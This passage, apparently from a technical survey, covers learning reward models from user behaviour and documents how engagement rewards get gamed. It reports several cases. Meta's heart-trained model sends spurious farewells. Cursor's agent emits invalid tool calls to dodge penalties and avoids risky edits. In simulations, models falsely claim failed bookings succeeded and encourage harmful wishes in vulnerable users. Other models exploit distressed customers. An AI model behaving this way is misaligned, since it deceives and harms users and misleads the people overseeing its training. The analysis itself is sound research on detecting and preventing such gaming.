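A team can avoid guessing what silence means by learning only from users who comment on a reply. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model this way from WildChat. They had a language model sort users' follow-up messages into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, no clear feedback, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction.

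In a preliminary sample of 10,000 follow-ups, 82% had no clear feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Liu, Zhang and Choi had found feedback in most second messages from the same collection. The gap is too large to be chance, so the two teams must have defined "feedback" very differently. Any such percentage depends heavily on the definition.

To find more positive examples, Peng and colleagues counted relevant follow-up questions as positive engagement. They also relabelled some unclear messages as positive if they closely resembled a positive one within two turns. This relabelling added about 12,300 examples, and when they checked 20 cases, they agreed with the reasoning behind it in 18. Discarding the remaining unclear messages left 186,000 examples, of which roughly 55,000 are positive. That is far more than explicit praise alone could supply, so most of the positive examples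 must rest on the assumption that a follow-up question is a good sign. But users also ask follow-up questions when an answer is incomplete, for example when a spreadsheet formula is still missing a step.

The remaining four levels become scores from 1 to 4. The model estimates the probabilities that a reply deserves more than 1, more than 2 and more than 3, and the reply's final score is 1 plus their sum. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is 2.5. This uses the order of the levels without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

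Users sometimes complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. The team found and fixed 572 labels that reflected such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. With the fix, the smaller of their two models preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, compared with only 28.5% without it. However, the model's accuracy in preferring a helpful answer to a needless refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. Han and colleagues tried to address the same bias by filtering their data with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped, and they relied on a separate safety reward instead.

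On standard tests, where a reward model picks the better of two replies, the larger WildReward model did best when style was misleading. It scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. It was weaker on the general RewardBench, scoring 86.0% when the best score was 95.1%. On a test of ordinary people's preferences it scored 62.5%, in the middle of the field, even though it learned from ordinary people.

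The model's confidence was well calibrated, with an average gap of 2.8 percentage points between predicted and actual accuracy, compared with 8.8 for one conventional model. The team fitted the conversion from score differences to confidence on half of a benchmark and checked it on the other half. The result therefore concerns choices between two benchmark replies and doesn't show that the model can predict what share of a product's users will be satisfied.

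The study also found that, with the number of examples held constant, data from ten times as many users consistently produced a better model. This supports limiting how many examples any one person can contribute, which would also reduce the influence of enthusiasts like those in the opening example.

Using WildReward to train an 8-billion-parameter model on its own replies raised the model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, two points more than with a conventional reward model. No live users took part. The data covers only English and Chinese conversations and leaves out people who closed the chat without giving feedback, whether satisfied or fed up.

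## Turning behaviour into comparisons a model can learn from

A reward model can learn from single replies that each carry a grade, as Peng and colleagues showed, but comparisons have a practical advantage. Suppose the feedback on a reply reflects its quality, q, plus the effect of the situation, c, which covers things like a cheerful user or an easy question. Preference training uses only the difference between two scores. For replies A and B in the same situation, that difference is

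(q_A + c) − (q_B + c) = q_A − q_B.

Comparing two replies from the same situation cancels out the situation's effect, even if nobody measured it. Ordinary logs hold only one reply for each situation, so the team has to find or create another.

| Where the two replies come from | What they share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Two replies shown side by side | User, prompt and moment | Place on the screen |
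| A reply and its regeneration | User and prompt | Order, and what the user now expects |
| Two turns of one session | User, character and early conversation | Prompt, position and everything in between |
| Replies to matched users | Whatever the team matched on | Mood, motives and anything else unrecorded |

Showing two replies side by side gives the cleanest comparison, but Chang and colleagues found that people read the left-hand reply faster than the right-hand one. A team that compares reading times should therefore assign the replies to sides at random.

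A single choice is also noisy. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a sample from user traffic, then trained reward models on different versions of the labels. Training on one randomly chosen label per pair raised agreement with the annotators' unanimous verdicts from 66.8% to 71.0%, about as much as training on the unanimous pairs alone. The same training raised agreement with single random labels only from 59.0% to 60.2%. A team can therefore train on noisy comparisons, but it needs cleaner ones to check whether the training worked.

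When a user asks for another version of a reply, the log gains a second reply to the same prompt. Kaon treats the replaced version as weakly negative, and a later version as more strongly positive if the user keeps reading and chatting. But MiniMax, the company behind the role-play app Talkie, reports in *A Deep Dive into the MiniMax-M2-her* that regenerations cluster at turning points in a story, such as a confession, where users want a "perfect moment". The first version may have been good, and the user may have stopped at the last one only because they ran out of patience. Kaon acknowledges this selection problem and recommends filtering the pairs with a reward model before training on them. Filtering removes noise, but it probably also removes pairs that would have corrected the reward model's mistakes.

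Matching different users leaves the most other explanations for a difference in engagement. A team could compare two new users who sent the same first message to the same character and received different replies. But by the tenth turn hardly any two conversations match, and users with identical records can still have opened the app for different reasons.

### Kaon's case for judging whole conversations

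Kaon proposes a training programme, *Temporal Preference Learning*, for companion apps, interactive fiction and other products where a conversation can run to hundreds of turns. Pairs from within one session are central to it. Kaon ranked its models by how their single replies did in offline comparisons, then by live measures such as retention and conversation depth. The two rankings often disagreed, and the offline winner frequently finished at or below the middle of the live ranking. Kaon's explanation is that users of these products care whether a character stays consistent, the story advances and early promises are kept, and comparing two isolated replies misses most of this.

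The premise is plausible, but Kaon doesn't report how many models it ranked. *TurnWise* (2026) partly supports the premise. It compares a model's replies in multi-turn conversations with its replies to equivalent standalone prompts, and concludes that conversational ability is distinct from single-prompt ability. However, it measures the quality of replies, not whether users return.

At Meta, by contrast, Nie and colleagues trained on fixed conversation histories and optimised only the final reply, and seven of their eight public releases raised engagement. *Regressing the Relative Future* also suggests a different cause for reversals like Kaon's. In offline data, another model usually wrote the earlier turns, whereas a live model has to continue from its own. A model can therefore do well on offline data and badly in live conversations even if single replies are the right thing to optimise.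 In that case, fresher prompts might be enough.

Kaon's objective replaces the plain sum of separate reply scores with a weighted sum, roughly

Σ γ(Δt) · r(sₜ, aₜ, earlier turns),

where sₜ is the state of the dialogue at turn t, aₜ is the reply, and γ is a weight that depends on the real time elapsed and treats effects within a session differently from effects across sessions. The score r combines the basic quality of the reply with its consistency with what came before and how far it moves the story forward, using adjustable weights.

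If a character promises at turn 5 to reveal a secret and does so at turn 15, this objective should reward the payoff. Kaon's claim that a standard reward model can't detect such payoffs is only partly true, because Meta's reward model also takes the conversation history as input and could in principle recognise at turn 15 that the promise was kept. But when it scores turn 5, it has no information about whether the character will keep the promise.

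*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* already develops algorithms for learning from a preference between two complete conversations. Kaon's more distinctive proposal is to obtain such preferences from logs and tag each one with a time horizon. Suppose a character can declare its love immediately (reply A) or hold back (reply B). A might be the preferred reply for the current turn, but B for the state of the story five turns later and for the session as a whole. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) makes a similar split for sales agents, with rules about repetition, length and tone for each turn and a separate reward for the session.

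The delayed labels are hard to obtain because if the user saw A, the log contains nothing about what would have followed B. *CollabLLM* (2025) addresses this by simulating conversations that could follow a reply and scoring them for task success and the user's experience. How well this works depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. Kaon instead relies on regenerations and same-session pairs.

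### Turn 10 against turn 20

Kaon explains same-session pairing with an example. The company first trained a reward model to predict whether a user was satisfied with a single reply, using reading speed as a feature. The model learned a real relationship, but in deployment its scores depended heavily on the rest of the conversation. If the user had been engaged in the first half, later replies got high scores even when they were getting worse.

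Kaon then switched to pairs of replies. Suppose that in a 20-turn conversation, the user reads the reply at turn 10 quickly and the conversation then deteriorates, but the user reads the reply at turn 20 slowly and stays engaged. The reply at turn 20 becomes the preferred example in the standard preference loss, and the reply at turn 10 becomes the rejected one.

Both turns come from the same user and the same character, so a slow reader no longer makes every reply look good. Kaon reports that this change improved the reward model's offline win rate but doesn't say by how much. It also attributes a 2.3% rise in seven-day retention to the change.

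Kaon's live test of a reward built from cleaned time signals, which it calls representative, had larger effects.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| New-user retention, one day | +5.9% ± 2.3 |
| New-user retention, three days | +9.2% ± 3.3 |
| New-user retention, seven days | +14.6% ± 3.9 |
| Drop-off rate | −10.3% ± 3.1 |
| Time spent chatting | +22.5% ± 1.4 |
| Messages sent | +22.7% ± 1.6 |

The training directly rewarded continued chatting, so the retention figures are more interesting than messages or chatting time. The rise in relative gain from 5.9% to 14.6% doesn't necessarily mean the benefit grew over the week. If 40%, 26% and 16% of new users normally returned after one, three and seven days, each gain would be roughly 24 extra users per thousand.

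These are a company's claims about its own product. Kaon's post gives no date, sample size or underlying retention rates, and it doesn't describe the baseline model. It refers to a live system with tens of millions of daily users, while GamesBeat's *Kaon AI raises $60M for GenAI entertainment* reports more than two million for the company's main app, Emochi. The 2.3% for same-session pairing also has no margin of error. If the margin was close to the ±3.9 in the table, the result is compatible with no effect.

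### What same-session pairs leave uncontrolled

The two turns in Kaon's example answer different messages from the user. In the notation used above, the difference between them is

(q₂₀ − q₁₀) + (c₂₀ − c₁₀),

and the second bracket is zero only if the effect of the situation is the same at both turns. Kaon says that pairing eliminates contamination from the context, but it eliminates only the part that stays constant through the session. If the user wrote a dull message before turn 10 and a vivid one before turn 20, the reward model can fit the label by scoring the user's writing.

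A model can also exploit position. If the later turn wins 70% of the pairs, a model that always favours the longer history will be right 70% of the time without using either reply. The team can prevent this by including equal numbers of pairs won by the earlier and the later turn. *STAIR* (Luan, 2025) proposes another remedy for tasks with several stages. It uses the timing of events to learn which moments belong to the same stage, and prioritises comparisons within a stage. In a story, that would mean comparing one quiet scene with another instead of with the climax.

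A more serious problem is that turn 20 depends on turn 10. If a character plants a clue at turn 10 that helps solve the mystery at turn 20, the user may well skim the clue and linger over the solution. Training on that pair discourages planting clues, even though Kaon wants to encourage delayed payoffs. Longer-term signals can't correct the label. The user's return the next day counts equally for both turns, and a count of later messages automatically favours turn 10 because ten more turns followed it.

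Late turns also exist only for users who stayed. Suppose 1,000 users reach turn 10, where half get a good reply and half get a bad one. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second reach turn 20, the team can pair turns 10 and 20 in 400 conversations with a good turn 10 but only 100 with a bad one. The pairs leave out four fifths of the bad replies, probably including the worst. MiniMax sees a marked drop in conversation turns after turn 20, so for a product like Talkie, pairs that use even later turns would leave out more.

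Slow reading may mean that someone likes a reply or that they are struggling with it. Chang and colleagues found that people tend to spend more time on replies they like. But Google Research's *Predicting Text Readability from Scrolling Interactions* found that the way people scroll through a text helps to predict how difficult it is. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* found that satisfaction collapsed in conversations that had long gaps between messages and became erratic in meaning towards the end.

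Still, behaviour within one conversation carries some information about preference. In part of their study, Chang and colleagues asked people whether they preferred the current reply or the previous one. A model with mouse and gaze records predicted the answer correctly 63% of the time, compared with 52% for a model that used only the text. The sample had only 248 comparisons, and the replies were one turn apart rather than ten. The researchers also trained on explicit answers, whereas Kaon infers the preference from behaviour.

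### A randomised check

An experiment could resolve most of these doubts. At one randomly chosen turn in each conversation, the product would generate two replies, show one at random and store the other. Nie and colleagues did something similar in pre-release tests. Annotators compared replies from two models at every turn, and the conversation continued with a randomly selected reply, regardless of the annotator's preference.

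The reward model trained on same-session pairs would then score both replies. If its scores reflect what users value, people who saw the higher-scoring reply should be less likely to leave abruptly in the next few turns and more likely to return. Each person sees one of the two replies at random, so the two groups have the same mix of prompts, positions and loyal users.

The team would need about 15,000 conversations in each group to distinguish an 11% chance of leaving within three turns from a 10% chance. A single reply will have less influence on whether someone returns the next day, and detecting a rise in the return rate from 40% to 40.5% would take about 150,000 conversations in each group. An app with two million daily users has enough conversations for both. The team could also ask a random sample of slow readers whether the reply was clear, which would show how often slow reading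 means confusion.

### Which turn caused the exit?

Suppose a user abandons a conversation at turn 20. Training the model to avoid whatever went wrong requires choosing which turns to penalise, a problem known as *credit assignment*.

A common training algorithm, GRPO, often avoids the question by treating all turns alike. It generates several conversations from the same starting point, gives each a reward R for its outcome, and computes

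(R − average reward) / standard deviation.

If three of four conversations succeed (R = 1) and one fails (R = 0), every turn in the failed conversation gets a credit of −1.73, including the good ones. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that an error and its later repair therefore receive the same credit. Its method adds credit based on the user's next message. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how models handle emotional conversations, uses a simulator that updates the user's emotional state after every reply, so training can reward the turns that improve that state.

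Kaon has real users, whose emotional state it can't observe. It worries that spreading the blame for an exit over a long conversation would make the model afraid to move the story forward. After setting aside natural endings, it therefore considers only a limited number of earlier turns and gives each one the weight

w = exp(−η · drift) · 1[break > δ].

*Drift* is how much the state of the conversation changes at that turn, measured as a distance between numerical representations of its meaning. *Break* is a score for inconsistency, such as a sudden change of personality or a broken promise. The last factor is 1 if the break score exceeds the threshold δ and 0 otherwise. η controls how strongly drift affects the weight.

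Kaon says that turns with both a large drift and a break should receive substantial blame. But the formula as printed gives less blame as drift grows. The example below uses invented values, with η = 2 and δ = 0.5.

| Turn | What happens | Drift | Break | Weight as printed | Weight with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The character gets the user's name wrong | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 1.49 |
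| 15 | The story moves to a new city, as the user asked | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | A friendly character turns hostile for no reason | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 4.95 |

The formula as printed assigns 77% of the blame to the wrong name and 23% to the sudden hostility. Reversing the sign, so that the first factor becomes exp(η · drift), swaps the two shares. That factor grows without limit as drift increases, so 1 − exp(−η · drift) might be a better choice. It gives the wrong name a weight of 0.33 and the hostility a weight of 0.80, and it assigns no blame to a turn without drift.

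The mistake may be only in the post, not in Kaon's code. Kaon also describes the weight as decaying, but the formula doesn't depend on how long before the exit a turn occurred. Perhaps Kaon meant the exponent to contain that distance instead of drift.

Even with the sign corrected, the rule can miss conversations that gradually become boring. If such a conversation contains no break, every turn gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from the exit. Kaon itself concludes that failure is usually a slow decline rather than one bad reply.

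The rule also doesn't establish whether the turn it identifies caused the exit. The user might have enjoyed the sudden hostility at turn 18 as a twist, then left to go to bed. To test this, the team could use the randomised replies described above to compare how often users leave after a reply with a break and after an alternative without one.

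## How models have gamed engagement rewards

Training makes a policy produce more of whatever its reward scores too highly. Several companies have described how this happened in their products, and experiments with simulated users suggest how much worse it could get.

### Rewards for surface features

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is the best documented case. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and training included a KL penalty. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

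| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per reply, live | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Safety score | – | Lower | Lower by a similar amount |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% rise means about 1,280 per million replies instead of 1,000. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%.

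Both heart-trained versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version also said goodbye to users who weren't leaving. When one user kept typing gibberish, it replied with repeated farewells. The reward model had learned a real correlation between farewells and hearts in its training data.

But the goodbyes explain very little of the 28% gain in hearts. If adding "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, as the training data suggest, raising its share from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would produce only about 2% more hearts. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, probably the warmer tone, which some users may truly prefer. Filtering out the word "bye" would have made the replies look better but left nearly all the reward's other effects in place.

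The team noticed the problem by reading replies and then counting how often the phrase appeared. They reported no visible reward hacking in the moderate version because it didn't repeat its goodbyes. That seems generous, since most of the rise in "bye" had already happened at the moderate weight, and one of their examples from that version answers a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you." They limited the gaming by trying different weights and considered the moderate one a healthy balance. For future training, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

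Reply length changed by no more than 2%, probably because the team had anticipated padding and made sure that the heart model's scores were hardly related to length. The gaming appeared in a feature they hadn't checked. Nie and colleagues compare the similar end-of-chat flattery in their thumbs-up data to the sycophancy in ChatGPT that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

GitHub originally optimised Copilot, its coding assistant, for the share of suggestions that developers accept. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A suggestion that finishes a variable name, for example, is easy to accept but saves little typing. The team therefore added other measures, including the number of suggested characters that developers accept and keep. An early version trained with reinforcement learning then wrote overlong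 completions padded with comments. GitHub doesn't explain which part of the reward favoured length, but any measure that counts characters could do so, because developers often leave harmless comments in the code.

The team added a penalty for unnecessary comments and reports that the finished model raised accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The two figures are more convincing together because padding could raise the character count and trivial suggestions could raise the acceptance rate, but neither trick alone would easily raise both.

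The main reward for a later Copilot model no longer comes from developers' behaviour. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by teams at Microsoft, describes a pass-or-fail reward from a language model, with extra graders for particular faults such as duplicated code. The teams use user behaviour as a check in A/B tests, but it still needs careful interpretation. Stopping ignored suggestions from reappearing cut dismissals per user by 22.4% without any change to the model. Developers probably welcomed this, but the suggestions were no better.

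Kuaishou had a similar problem with push notifications. In *PushGen*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) used small live tests to train a reward model that predicts which of two notifications for the same video will get more clicks. People click more when a notification mentions a pop idol or a specific number. The team explored reinforcement learning with this reward model and warns that it can amplify these preferences until notifications include details that aren't in the video. They don't report how often this happened.

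They postponed reinforcement learning. Instead, a model trained on good past notifications writes several candidates, and the reward model picks one. In a live test, clicks on the replaced notifications rose by 14.1% and daily active users by 0.067%. The reward model still scores texts with idol names higher, but it can only choose among texts that the other model would have written anyway.

### Gaps in data handling

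Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent Composer on real users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes two failures caused by the way the company turned logs into rewards, rather than by users' tastes.

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing structured requests known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example in which a tool call was invalid. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward.

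Training can strengthen a behaviour that it never rewarded, probably by making the alternatives less likely. Suppose that on some difficult task the model writes a working edit 10% of the time, a failing edit 85% of the time and a broken call 5% of the time. If negative rewards halve the weight on failing edits and leave the other weights unchanged, the shares become 17%, 74% and 9%. The share of broken calls nearly doubles, even though none were rewarded. Cursor's fix was to include broken calls as negative examples.

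The other failure was that Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward had no point at which asking became worse than editing. Cursor noticed the editing rate falling in its monitoring and stabilised it by changing the reward function, but doesn't give the new formula.

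Meta's models trained on heart reactions asked too few questions because users rarely put a heart on one, whereas Composer asked too many because its reward didn't penalize them. Whether a reward produces too many questions or too few depends on how it scores a turn that delivers no finished work, so builders should decide this before training.

Cursor reports these A/B results for Composer 1.5:

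| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

The results are for the training method as a whole rather than the two fixes, and they have no margins of error. The share of edits that survive could also rise if the agent asks questions to avoid risky edits, which is the behaviour Cursor had to correct. Suppose that, of 100 requests, 80 lead to easy edits that survive 90% of the time and 20 lead to risky edits that survive 40% of the time, so 80 edits survive. If the agent asks a question instead of making half the risky edits, 76 of 90 survive. The survival rate rises from 80% to 84%, but users keep four fewer edits. Counting surviving edits per request would show this loss.

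### Influence on the user who gives the feedback

A model can also raise its reward by changing what users believe or exploiting their weaknesses. Training a model on real users to study this would be unethical, so in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate the users. The simulated users rated the replies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations and collected new ones.

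| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs again | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after doing it | To leave out the risks |
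| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The model had been through safety training and behaved well at first in nearly all of these settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the basic experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people prefer a hard truth. They made only some users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and had the others penalise harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

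Honest ratings from the other 98% of users would protect the minority if the model had to treat everyone alike. But a model that can tell the groups apart gets the most reward by satisfying each separately, so the majority's ratings only train it to behave well with the majority. An average safety score would barely change, and someone who read 30 random conversations from that experiment would have only a 45% chance of seeing even one with a vulnerable user.

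Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the problem either. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity were often about the same as before training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference. The researchers then added conventional safety data to each round of training. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harm in therapy chats, but it improved the benchmark scores, so a team relying on those scores would have thought the fix had worked.

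Filtering worked better, but not reliably. Before each round of training, GPT-4o-mini removed conversations that it classified as harmful. This often reduced the harm, although none of the four filtering methods was best in every case. In the booking experiment, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This was harder for GPT-4o-mini to recognise as harmful. A company can catch the original false claims more simply by checking its logs, which contain the failed tool calls that users can't see.

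These experiments show that such a reward can produce manipulation, but they don't measure how often real users would reward it. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and they concede that the advice scenario is unrealistic. They also report that the exact clue to a user's vulnerability didn't matter, and that the targeting persisted when the background didn't call the user gullible. The targeting of a minority of users therefore doesn't seem to depend on an unusually obvious label.

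In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had 20 simulated people choose between pairs of sales pitches, campaign messages or social media posts, and trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, on the winners. Harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The effects varied widely. With one training method, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, though both models became more popular with the audience.

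In El and Zou's sales task, people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so training on simulated customers produced text that also appealed to real ones. The same model's rate of misrepresentation rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. The paper's abstract reports the sales gain from one training method alongside the rise in deception from the other, so its two sales figures describe different models.

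In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models exploit vulnerable customers when a company gives the models a hidden sales goal. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended without a goal, then told it to promote the other. For example, an airline's assistant with no goal recommended a $420 refund over a $150 voucher every time. When told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as an argument for it. Twelve of 15 models exploited distress or financial strain in this way. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever promoted the option it was told to. The models were following instructions, so the study doesn't show that engagement training causes such behaviour, but it does show that many recent models can do it without further training.

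It also suggests why filtering is difficult. General-purpose language models that saw only the conversation recognised exploitative sales talk with at most 62% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79% but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. Knowing the hidden goal helps a great deal. When two labelling models knew it and agreed with each other, their verdicts matched the human annotators' on 96% of clear cases. A company that filters its own training data knows which signal it rewards, so it should give the judge that information.

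Real chat logs contain patterns that a reward for continued conversation could reinforce. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These correlations may not be causal, since people who want a romance may simply write more, but a reward model trained on the same logs would still learn them.

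### Is live feedback harder to game?

Some companies respond to reward hacking by removing the learned reward model and training directly on what users do. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more to exploit but makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on Kuaishou's video recommender, goes further, stating that rewards based on user feedback can avoid reward hacking.

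The reasoning is sound for one kind of error. We can split the gap between a learned reward and the intended goal into two parts:

learned reward − goal = (learned reward − live signal) + (live signal − goal).

Using live feedback instead of a reward model's predictions removes the model's prediction error. That error can be large, because a reward model may give absurd scores to outputs unlike anything in its training data. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) gives this as one reason a recommender can raise its score without recommending anything better. *OneSearch-V2* (2026) replaced its reward model with direct feedback partly because such models overfit to a narrow part of the logs.

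The second bracket remains and accounts for most of the cases above. Meta's heart model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, as the live test confirmed. Idol names do attract clicks. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study rated the replies themselves, with no learned reward model, and Cursor's two failures occurred during live training. Replacing the reward model with live feedback would have prevented none of these failures.

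OneRec-V2's experiment is weaker evidence than its claim suggests. The live-feedback version compares each viewing with the same user's other viewings of similar length. It treats the top quarter as positive examples, treats explicit dislikes as negative ones, and ignores the rest. The table gives results for Kuaishou's main app, relative to the previous recommender.

| Measure | Reward model | Live feedback | Both |
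|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Watch time | +0.54% | +0.61% | +0.12% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Shares | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

Live feedback raised time in the app by 0.03 percentage points more than the reward model did, with no stated margin of error, but did much worse on likes, comments and shares. On Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, live feedback led by 0.05 points on time in the app, but the reward model raised watch time more. The report's explanation is that the reward model combines several goals, while the live reward comes mainly from watch time. The comparison therefore tests the definition of success as much as the source of reward, and it doesn't measure gaming directly.

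In a further test, the finished OneRec-V2, which used only live feedback, handled all requests from one group of users. Likes rose by 15% on the main app and 13% on Lite, but views of cold-start videos, which are new and have little viewing history, fell by 44.7% and 36.7%. The report calls this a critical challenge. The new system also had a different architecture, so the reward may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, user feedback is a poor safeguard against this drop, because users can't dislike videos they are never shown.

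Cursor's argument is strongest where users can check the result quickly. When code breaks, the developer complains or undoes the edit, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. A flattered user may never complain, and a traveller whose booking was never made may find out only at the airport, after giving a thumbs-up. Cursor also describes each attempted hack as a kind of bug report, but someone still has to notice the hack. The team discovered from a chart of the editing rate, which the reward didn't include, that Composer was avoiding risky edits; users hadn't reported it.

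### Traces in the logs

Each kind of gaming should change something that the reward doesn't measure. The last column separates changes that the source reported from changes that follow from the mechanism but still need checking in a real product.

| Mechanism | Case | Trace to look for | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surface feature attracts reactions | Meta's goodbyes | A phrase spreads to conversations where it doesn't fit | Reported |
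| Padding counts as useful output | Copilot's comments | Suggestions get longer and contain more comments | Reported |
| The data pipeline drops failures | Cursor's broken tool calls | The share of discarded examples rises, especially on hard tasks | Inferred |
| Doing nothing costs nothing | Cursor's clarifying questions | Edits per request fall | Reported |
| Users can't check a claim | Simulated bookings | A message claims success after a failed tool call | Inferred |
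| Agreement earns approval | Simulated political chats | Answers to the same question change with the user's stated opinion | Inferred |
| A minority rewards harmful replies | Simulated therapy chats | Replies to the same request change with what users reveal about themselves | Reported in simulation |
| Feedback covers only what users see | OneRec-V2's new videos | Likes rise while views of new videos fall | Reported, cause uncertain |

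## Guardrails in the training objective

By the time a team finds one of these traces, it has already trained a model that games its reward. From the start, changing the reward can reduce the benefit of gaming it. This usually means adding a second measurement, such as a quality score or how far the model has moved from its old version, but the model may then learn to game that measurement instead.

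### A quality gate on time

Kaon lets reading time count only to the extent that a reply is also good. It multiplies the time signal by

gate = sigmoid(q − q₀) × penalty,

where q is a separate quality score based on information density, lack of repetition and progress in the story, and q₀ is the threshold. The penalty is a factor that shrinks the reward for repetitive replies, stock reassurance and text that adds little. The purpose is to stop padding. The rewards below are for invented replies.

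| Reply | Reading time | q − q₀ | Penalty | Gate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 60 s | −2 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 3.6 |
| Concise | 30 s | +2 | 1 | 0.88 | 26.4 |
| Padded, but the quality score overrates it | 60 s | +2 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 26.4 |
| Padded, and it also escapes the penalty | 60 s | +2 | 1 | 0.88 | 52.8 |

If the reward depended only on reading time, the padded reply would get twice as much as the concise one. With the gate, the concise reply gets more than seven times as much as the padded one, but only if the quality score detects padding. If it doesn't, both replies get the same reward, and if the padded reply also avoids the penalty, it gets twice as much as the concise one.

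The gate therefore shifts much of the optimisation pressure onto the quality score. For the padded reply in the first row, one more point of quality multiplies the reward by 2.3, which is more than the policy would gain by doubling the reading time. For the concise reply, one more point adds only 8%, so increasing the reading time becomes the easier way to raise the reward. Kaon also normalises for length, which should limit this incentive.

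The first of the formula's two practical problems is scale. If q runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the sigmoid only varies between 0.38 and 0.62. Without the penalty, the worst possible 60-second reply would get a reward of 22.7 and the best possible 30-second reply 18.7. The team has to rescale the quality score so that good and bad replies differ by several points.

Negative scores are also a problem. A reading time corrected for length can fall below zero, like the −0.5 for the 300-word reply in the earlier example. Multiplying that by a gate of 0.88 gives −0.44, while a gate of 0.12 gives −0.06, so the policy would get a higher reward for writing a worse reply. Percentiles, which Kaon recommends for other reasons, avoid this because they are never negative.

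The evidence for the gate is indirect, because Kaon's live test changed several things at once and Kaon reports no comparison of results with and without the gate.

### Weighted sums and floors

Most teams have several scores to combine, and the simplest method is a weighted sum. Suppose a team has three possible versions of a model, with scores invented for this example. The team uses weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and 0.1 for engagement, the same as the moderate version in Meta's experiment with hearts.

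| Version | Helpfulness | Safety | Engagement | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| Warmer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| Flattering | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.35 |

The flattering version wins although it is half as safe. With these weights, a three-point gain in engagement offsets a one-point loss in safety, however much that loss harms users. Halving the engagement weight to 0.05 would only produce a tie between the warmer and the flattering version, and a slightly more engaging flattering version would win again.

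The alternative is to maximise engagement subject to floors:

maximise E[e] − β · KL, subject to E[h] ≥ h₀ and E[s] ≥ s₀.

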